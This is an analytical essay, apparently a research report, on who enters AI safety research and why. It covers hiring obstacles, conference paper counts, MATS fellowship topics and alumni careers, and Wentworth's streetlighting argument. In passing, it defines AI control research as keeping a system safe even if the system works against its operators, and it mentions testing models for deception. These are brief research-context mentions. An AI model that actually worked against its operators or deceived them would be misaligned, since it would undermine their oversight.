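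Trouble in their own professions also pushed some people towards AI safety, though usually not because AI could do their jobs. Five interviewees thought public discussion of AI risk was reaching new professions just as upheaval in government, charities and large technology companies left experienced people looking for work with a mission. Someone who had lost a government job to budget cuts could have taken up AI safety for very different reasons from a mathematician who had seen a model solve their favourite problem.

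The sample probably overstates how devoted the newcomers are. Most of the career-changers came forward after the interviewers published an earlier article about hiring in AI safety. People frustrated by a long job search had more reason to respond than people who had applied for two well-paid jobs and then lost interest. The interviewers also did not separate people who had found work in the field from those still trying.

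Getting into AI safety was difficult even for strong candidates. One organisation received 670 applications for a single job. A senior professional went through eight stages over eight months, including eight hours of tests, for a post managing a small team. Seven of the career-changers had come to feel they could not keep going. Three had won career-change grants or paid fellowships, but others found the grant process as opaque as the hiring.

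Employers also had trouble judging applicants. Some applicants sent CVs that matched the advertisement too perfectly to be true, then struggled to discuss them on a call. At one organisation, people with impressive operational experience did surprisingly badly in trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. Employers therefore cannot safely assume that long experience in another profession will carry over.

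But some of the tests seem to have measured familiarity with the community instead. Five people on the hiring side described questions about values that really tested which events candidates had attended and whether they used the right vocabulary. Nine candidates said they did not know which signals mattered. Separately, someone with more than 20 years in public health recalled several people in AI safety saying that former government employees were too rigid for the work.

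These obstacles affect who enters AI safety from threatened professions. Someone who has just lost their job has the strongest reason to move, but the least money to live on during months of unpaid applications. Those who last will often have savings, a partner with a salary or unusual determination, much like the people who lived on small grants in the lean years. The vocabulary test favours people who have spent longest around the community, whatever their motives, so an organisation could turn away a newcomer who gave up a good salary and hire someone who had only learned what to say.

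### Whether a push makes motives worse

If AI only made other careers less attractive, people joining alignment research would on average care less about the mission, as in a recession. But in 2026 the same events could change both people's career prospects and their beliefs about AI. A mathematician who then applied to an alignment programme might be unable to say which change was the real reason, and there may be no correct answer.

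It would be more useful to compare tenured professors with postdocs, who have seen the same results but have much less secure salaries. If both groups became more interested in alignment, changed beliefs would be a likely explanation, whereas a rise only among postdocs would suggest that job prospects mattered more. A similar comparison is possible between branches of mathematics, because AI has solved far more problems in some than in others. Neither comparison would be perfect, since a professor with a secure salary can still lose the pleasure of the work, and postdocs can move more easily.

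Being pushed out of other professions could also bring more able people into the field. Teachers and academic economists who entered during recessions were better at their work than those who entered at other times, and alignment programmes may now be attracting people who would otherwise have won good academic posts. But recessions did not make good teaching or economic research less useful, whereas AI is reducing the value of proving theorems and may also reduce how much help alignment researchers need with proofs. An outstanding mathematician will be an outstanding alignment researcher only if other qualities carry over, such as persistence or skill at choosing questions.

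It will also be harder to learn anything from who stays. The recession economists who stayed in academia turned down a real alternative once business recovered. But if academic mathematics never recovers, someone pushed out of it in 2026 could spend thirty years in alignment because they had nothing to go back to.

The push out of a threatened profession also does not lead to safety work in particular. AI companies want mathematicians for capabilities research too, and Coda Story describes a fear that promising young mathematicians will end up refining the companies' proprietary algorithms. Capabilities work may suit someone who only needs a new career just as well.

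## What each cohort worked on and where its members went

People leave better records of their papers, projects and jobs than of their motives. If boom cohorts care less about the danger from AI, they might choose different problems from earlier entrants or leave sooner for better-paid capabilities research. But topics and careers can also change for reasons unrelated to who entered.

### Safety papers at the main conferences

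ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS are the main machine-learning conferences. In 2026, researchers gave a language model the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers these conferences had accepted since 2019. The model put each paper into one of four classes: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities.

| Conference year | Papers on safety | All papers accepted | Safety as a share of all |
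|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

*Whose Safety?*, the count described earlier, covers more papers and classifies more of them as safety research, but both counts more than tripled between 2023 and 2024. Papers come out months after the research, so most of that increase probably reflects work done after ChatGPT's release.

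The same model applied the same rules to papers from every year, so the definition of safety stayed fixed, but authors' wording may have changed. Calling a paper AI safety became more attractive as the subject gained prestige, and a classifier that reads only the abstract tends to label a paper as safety if the abstract describes it that way.

The systems that researchers study also changed. Suppose 3% of papers every year test how easily someone can trick a model. The classifier might count such a paper as reliability research if the model sorts images, and as AI safety if the model is a chatbot. Once all these researchers had switched to chatbots, safety's share of papers would be three percentage points higher, even though nobody had become more worried about AI. In the real data, a quarter of the safety papers are about adversarial robustness or red-teaming, which both involve trying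 to make models misbehave. The data are public, so someone could test for this effect by deleting the sentences that promote each paper's importance and classifying the rest.

Most of the growth came from outside the organisations people usually associate with AI safety. The researchers searched the papers for links to a list of safety organisations, fellowships and funders. They found a link for 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019, but for only 150 of the 954 they could check from 2026. They think they missed about a tenth of the links, which is too few to matter here. The number of papers with a link grew thirtyfold, while the number without one grew two-hundredfold. Many of the people who wrote the unlinked papers are probably academics and company researchers who changed topic, like the cancer biologists in Fujimura's account. Fellowships have the best data on newcomers, but hardly any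 of it is about these people.

### From theory to experiments

Few papers at these conferences follow up on MIRI's puzzles. Agent foundations, the theoretical study of systems that pursue goals, accounts for 27 of the 2,328 safety papers, compared with 657 for interpretability and 457 for alignment training, which includes methods such as RLHF. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023.

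Theorists post much of their work on forums, so these figures make theory look rarer than it is. The figures also miss a lot of experimental work. They include only nine papers on AI control, which tries to keep a system safe to use even if it is working against its operators, although many MATS mentors study it. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* estimates that more than 80% of full-time safety researchers do empirical work. This is one person's guess, but it is about researchers rather than conference papers.

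The clearest recent change at MATS was within experimental work, where interpretability's share probably fell a good deal. In winter 2023–24, 52% of fellows' presentations featured interpretability, and MATS planned to make it less dominant. In a January 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd said that about 27% of the programme was on evaluations, which test what AI systems can do and how they behave, and 26% was on interpretability. Oversight and control had 18%, agency 12%, governance 10% and security 9%. The two measures of interpretability differ, since a presentation can feature it without being mainly about it.

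Fellows' own preferences may have had little to do with this. MATS first chooses its mentors, with advice from a committee of 20 to 40 researchers and heads of organisations, and then looks for fellows who suit the mentors' projects. If MATS chooses fewer interpretability mentors, fewer fellows do interpretability, whatever applicants prefer. In early 2024, MATS had about 60 fellows and estimated that the whole field had about 500 technical researchers. Its staff worried that their choice of mentors could unintentionally steer the field.

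A wider survey of projects has the same limitation. For *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Garg collected the projects and mentors publicly listed by MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp and labelled them by theme. Garg treats each project as a senior researcher's bet on what the next generation should learn. The lists are good evidence of what mentors want to supervise, but newcomers might have chosen different projects.

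Application forms show newcomers' own choices more directly. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 1,683 of the 2,203 applicants for summer 2026 chose the empirical track and 687 chose theory. Applicants could choose more than one track, and the totals imply that at least 167 chose both. Mentors ranked 10.9% of applicants who chose theory and 8.7% of those who chose empirical work, so an interest in theory did not obviously hurt anyone's chances. However, at least 17 of the 36 theory applicants who received offers had also chosen empirical work, and they may have ended up running experiments.

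These tracks were new in 2026, so there are no matching figures for earlier cohorts. Applicants also knew roughly what MATS offered, so someone who preferred theory but saw few theoretical mentors could have chosen the empirical track or not applied.

### Wentworth's argument about easy problems

John Wentworth makes the best-known argument that growth has distorted the field's research in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He thinks most safety researchers work on problems because they are easy, when they should work on the ones most likely to decide whether humanity survives. He calls this streetlighting, after the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

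Wentworth imagines two graduates who join a programme such as MATS. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when something has tampered with the sensors people rely on. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge who is right. He has some small, visible results, so he keeps going and funders keep paying him, even though nobody can easily measure whether his work makes human survival more likely.

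This can have a large effect when it is repeated across a field. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and that each year 40% of the first group and 80% of the second continue. After three years, about 3 people still work on the hard problems and 26 on the easy ones, even though nobody's taste in problems has changed.

Wentworth thinks AI companies select safety views in a similar way. A chief executive who wants to build powerful AI quickly can consult two safety thinkers, one who thinks this can't be done safely and one whose views leave some room for it, and adopt the second one's views as company policy.

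Wentworth also thinks people turn away from hard problems before any funder can discourage them. His third newcomer, Carol, starts working on latent knowledge and briefly wonders how to solve it without trusting the sensors at all. She sees nowhere to begin, flinches, and goes back to something easier. She may tell herself that partial progress is still useful, or that future AI systems will solve the hard part. More often, in his view, she just doesn't think about it, because her friends treat her work as useful.

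This kind of selection cannot by itself explain a difference between boom and lean cohorts. It affects every cohort and has affected the older ones longest, so they should now have the smallest share of people working on hard problems. But the field has the opposite reputation, with veterans seen as the theorists and newcomers as the experimenters. Either the pressure to show results was weaker in the lean years, or the newcomers differ from the people who joined then.

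Wentworth blames the newcomers' background. He believes most of them in recent years came through effective altruist student clubs, whose members he describes as fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates from fairly typical universities. He estimates people need roughly the ability and knowledge of a physics postdoc to see how to approach the hard problems, and thinks a short course can't provide that. He would recruit physicists instead and let them form a community largely separate from the existing field.

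A critical reviewer of the post wrote that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows. Data from winter 2023–24 partly supports the reviewer: 28% of fellows had or were pursuing a doctorate, and another 30% had or were pursuing a master's degree. But Wentworth's claim was about where people first encountered alignment, and someone can join a student club at 19 and apply to MATS at 26. He also says that a doctorate in machine learning counts for less than one in physics, so degrees alone can't refute him.

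The same reviewer argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation, because working on a problem nobody can make progress on is a poor use of a career. Another reviewer liked Wentworth's account of flinching and his criticism of the recruiting, but thought people could do excellent work by following well-developed curiosity, without confronting the central problem directly.

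The most serious weakness is that Wentworth takes streetlighting as given. He links to other essays for evidence that most alignment research misses the important problems, and asks readers to argue about it there. Someone who disagrees about which problems are important will read the story of Alice and Bob as an ordinary case of one project failing and another working.

### Better models, mentors and deadlines

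Experiments may have become more common just because they became possible. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that larger models had opened up essential safety research that was impossible on small ones. He said interpretability became more interesting once models contained coherent concepts to find, and the first interesting debate experiments weren't possible until models could argue well enough. He doubted that control research could have gone as well without better models. He also thought the first MATS cohorts had somewhat less direction than later ones.

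Wentworth cites debate as an easy problem, while Kidd cites it as one that has only recently become possible to work on. Both could be right, because an experiment that becomes feasible also becomes a quicker way to produce a result. But if better models were the main cause of the shift, people who entered years ago should have changed direction along with the newcomers.

Some experienced researchers also moved to more practical work. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reported that over the previous year Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up the ambitious goal of reverse-engineering neural networks. It had turned to problems it could help solve directly, using experiments to measure its progress. The team's leaders were already established in the field, so this is a period effect, a change among people already working in it. It doesn't prove that better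 models caused the shift, since Wentworth could say that veterans also flinch from hard problems. But it shows that practical work can increase without a new kind of recruit.

Mentors and employers also wanted experimenters. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly in technical AI safety. They strongly preferred Iterators, who can quickly run experiments on an existing agenda. Organisations typically had one Connector, the founder, and hired everyone else to work on the founder's agenda. Kidd said on the podcast that "everyone wants to be an ideas guy", but very few people want to hire one. So a newcomer who wanted a job in 2025 had a good reason to learn to run experiments, even if they thought the field needed new ideas more.

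The interviews also revealed a shortage of people to supervise newcomers. Even organisations with money couldn't hire many juniors, because each senior researcher can supervise only a few well. MATS had seen the same problem in winter 2023–24, when 95% of mentors said that taking another fellow would have slowed their own research. Employers responded by hiring only people who needed little supervision, and they relied heavily on their own experience of working with a candidate or that of someone they trusted. That gives fellows another reason to work on their mentor's agenda, since the mentor's reference may decide whether a fellow gets a job.

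Most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over routine experiments. Experienced engineers were already getting much more out of AI coding tools than juniors, who often accepted badly designed code. In January 2026, though, Kidd predicted that Amplifiers, who manage people and projects, would soon be the most in demand. The interviewer had not checked how well similar forecasts from 2024 had held up. MATS calls the report a synthesis of impressions, and organisations that say they will want Connectors may still hire Iterators.

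Short fellowships give people a further reason to choose problems that produce visible results. When Anthropic launched its six-month fellowship, it aimed for every fellow to finish a safety paper as first or joint first author. Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025 and that over 65% have published work from their fellowship. MATS reports that 75% of fellows in its 2024 extension published their results in some form, including forum posts and code. Kidd warned on the podcast that fellows who leave without a good result often can't get a job on the programme's name alone.

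This pressure fits Wentworth's selection model well, but it can affect people who neither flinch from hard problems nor lack ability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an easy project has an 80% chance of yielding a modest paper in three months, and a hard one has a 10% chance of yielding a breakthrough in three years. A fellow who chooses the hard project will almost certainly have nothing to show when the fellowship ends. Even a fellow who would prefer it may therefore choose the easy one, to stay in the field long enough to try the hard one later. By then they may have a team and a reputation built on the easier work.

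Several employers told MATS that three-month projects were often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Some wanted longer trials, while others suggested four-week trials so they could assess four or five times as many people. Four-week trials would probably favour quick results even more than three-month projects do.

Funding may therefore explain much of what looks like a difference in taste. In the lean years, someone at MIRI or living on savings could spend years on a question without producing a publishable answer. People who entered during the boom had more places to go but faced more deadlines. If boom-era fellows with several years of secure funding still chose the same problems as the rest of their cohort, that would be much better evidence that their tastes differed from those of the early entrants.

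### Where fellows went

MATS has published several figures on what its former fellows did next, and an outside researcher has looked at a wider group. The results look inconsistent at first.

| Evidence | People covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Survey in 2024 | 72 alumni of MATS's first four rounds | 78% in alignment research, 1.4% in capabilities |
| Later career records | MATS alumni employed in safety or capabilities | 8 in safety for every 1 in capabilities |
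| MATS's website, late 2026 | All pre-2026 alumni | 75% in "AI alignment, transparency, and security" |
| Online profiles | 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS | About 4.5% at leading AI companies, outside safety teams |

The lowest figure, 1.4%, is one person out of the 72 alumni who replied in time when MATS asked them to choose a category for their work. About 35 of the 72 were working or interning in alignment, and 21 were doing alignment research independently. Two more people said they worked on capabilities but replied too late to be counted. Including them would have lowered the ratio of safety jobs to capabilities jobs from 35:1 to about 12:1, not far from the later 8:1.

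The three answers also show how hard it is to decide what counts as capabilities research. One person was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which builds the company's basic models. Another described their job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic". The third was working on start-ups meant to improve AI safety, which many people would not call capabilities research.

Only 46% of the alumni answered the 2024 survey, so about 85 people did not. Alumni who had left to make AI more powerful may have been less keen to tell a safety programme about it. If one in ten of those who didn't answer worked on capabilities, the share for all alumni would have been about 6%.

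The share of a cohort working on capabilities can also depend on how much time has passed. As an invented example, suppose 3% of the alumni still in safety move to capabilities work each year. After one year, 3% of a cohort would have moved, and after four years about 11%. That is also roughly the capabilities share when alumni in safety jobs outnumber those in capabilities jobs 8 to 1. A low early figure and a higher later one could therefore come from identical cohorts measured at different ages.

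The 8 to 1 ratio leaves out independent researchers, students and everyone employed in neither kind of work. The 75% on MATS's website covers all alumni from before 2026, but MATS does not explain how it decided who counts, and the category includes security work, which the 2024 survey did not list. The fall from 78% to 75% is therefore not evidence that newer fellows are less committed. If the 8 to 1 ratio and the 75% used the same definitions, about 9% of alumni would be in capabilities and 16% in something else.

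The online profiles cover people from nine fellowships. Several of these are in policy or journalism, and their members seldom get jobs training models. Roughly 30 people work at leading AI companies outside safety teams, and some of them may have policy or product jobs rather than jobs training models. If all 30 had come from MATS, they would make up 14% of its 218 profiles. The researcher judged by eye who worked in AI safety and considered the results a rough guide.

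The employment categories in MATS's own 2025 alumni survey overlap so much that they are nearly useless. Among the 18 respondents who had most recently taken part in the extension after summer 2025, 94% counted as working at an AI safety organisation and 100% as working at a leading AI company. The survey would otherwise be the best way to compare cohorts, because it breaks the answers down by round, though each round has only 4 to 20 respondents, who chose whether to respond.

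Of the alumni whose last round was summer 2023, 70% had published something since, compared with 40% of those from summer 2025. The second group had only just finished, so the gap doesn't show that quality fell. The difference in time also affects the figures for later funding, which 90% of the summer 2023 group and 20% of the summer 2025 group had received. Earlier alumni may also have relied more on grants because fewer organisations were hiring.

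Individual answers to the 2024 survey suggest what the categories leave out. One alumnus was a postdoc in other subjects and thought about alignment in their spare time. Another had been applying for safety jobs for years, found short grants too stressful, and was starting to doubt that they would make a difference. A third said that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, would not exist without MATS. In a headcount, the first two count as losses, and an organisation's founder counts the same as one of its interns.

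Fellowships are only one way into alignment research. Hiring managers told MATS that leading AI companies mostly choose engineers they already employ for jobs applying safety research to products. Some of these engineers presumably joined to work on capabilities and moved to safety later. Alumni figures include people who move from safety to capabilities but leave out most of those who move the other way.

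### Whether recruitment feeds capabilities research

People have long worried that programmes meant to make AI safer also supply staff to the companies that make it more powerful, and the AIRCS participant who went to OpenAI is an early example. In *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns*, a 2023 reply to critics, MATS argued that most of its fellows would have worked in AI anyway. The typical fellow was already a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates. MATS also tried to deter people who only wanted an AI career by paying much less than an industry internship and asking applicants difficult questions about safety.

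That defence was easier to make in 2023 than it is now. Kidd said in January 2026 that about 20% of fellows had no bachelor's degree yet, and people at that stage have had less time to settle on a career. MATS has also become much better known, so a low stipend is less likely to deter someone who wants its name on their CV.

MATS also argued that one more typical fellow working on safety was worth 5 to 10 more typical capabilities researchers. Its reasons were that safety was more neglected and that most capabilities researchers worked on harmless things such as image generation. On that view, a cohort that produced 50 safety researchers and 5 capabilities researchers would do far more good than harm. Someone from MATS later guessed that it would take about 100 new capabilities researchers to cancel out one new safety researcher, but also considered 10 a reasonable estimate.

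A simple model shows where a figure of 10 could come from. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and that dangerous AI will arrive after 100,000 person-years of capabilities research. That will take 10 years, during which safety researchers will do 10,000 person-years of work. If a programme adds 500 people to each side, dangerous AI arrives about six months sooner, but safety researchers do nearly 14,300 person-years of work by then. To leave the amount of safety work unchanged, the programme would have to add ten capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, which is the existing ratio between the two groups.

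By that measure, a programme with a ratio of 8 to 1 in favour of safety is clearly worthwhile. But the model assumes everyone is equally productive, whereas former fellows who join a leading company's pretraining team are likely to speed up dangerous AI much more than the average capabilities researcher. It also places no value on time itself. If governments need those six months to pass laws, more safety research may not make up for losing them.

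Critics also note that the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had connections to the early community worried about existential risk. They argue that if field-builders caused those companies to exist, field-builders may have done more harm than all their fellowships have done good. Defenders answer that field-building would then also deserve credit for the wider movement that warned about AI, without which the world might be facing the same danger later but less prepared. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the movement, and people disagree about how much later the technology would have come.

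One critic proposed judging programmes by where they send people. The critic considers a programme harmful if it mostly places recruits where they benefit from building more powerful AI, and useful if it places them where they benefit from helping others understand what is happening. By that standard, some safety jobs at AI companies would count against a programme, even though alumni surveys count them as successes.

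Safety work may not be separable from capabilities work anyway. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that "all safety work is capabilities work". RLHF, for example, also made models useful enough to sell, which attracted money and talent to the whole industry. He was unsure whether developing it had been a mistake, and thought someone else would soon have done it. If he is right, even a programme whose alumni all stay in safety could speed up AI, and comparing the number of safety and capabilities jobs they take would not show this.

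The effect of one extra capabilities researcher has probably shrunk as the industry has grown. When few people worked on powerful AI, persuading a gifted programmer that it mattered could make a noticeable difference. Companies now have many candidates who want to build it, so a fellow who takes a capabilities job may displace someone nearly as good. The same could be true of safety jobs that attract hundreds of applicants, in which case a recruit to either side would matter less than these calculations suggest. But AI safety employers say they struggle to find people who can work without close supervision, and a fellow who can would be much harder to replace.
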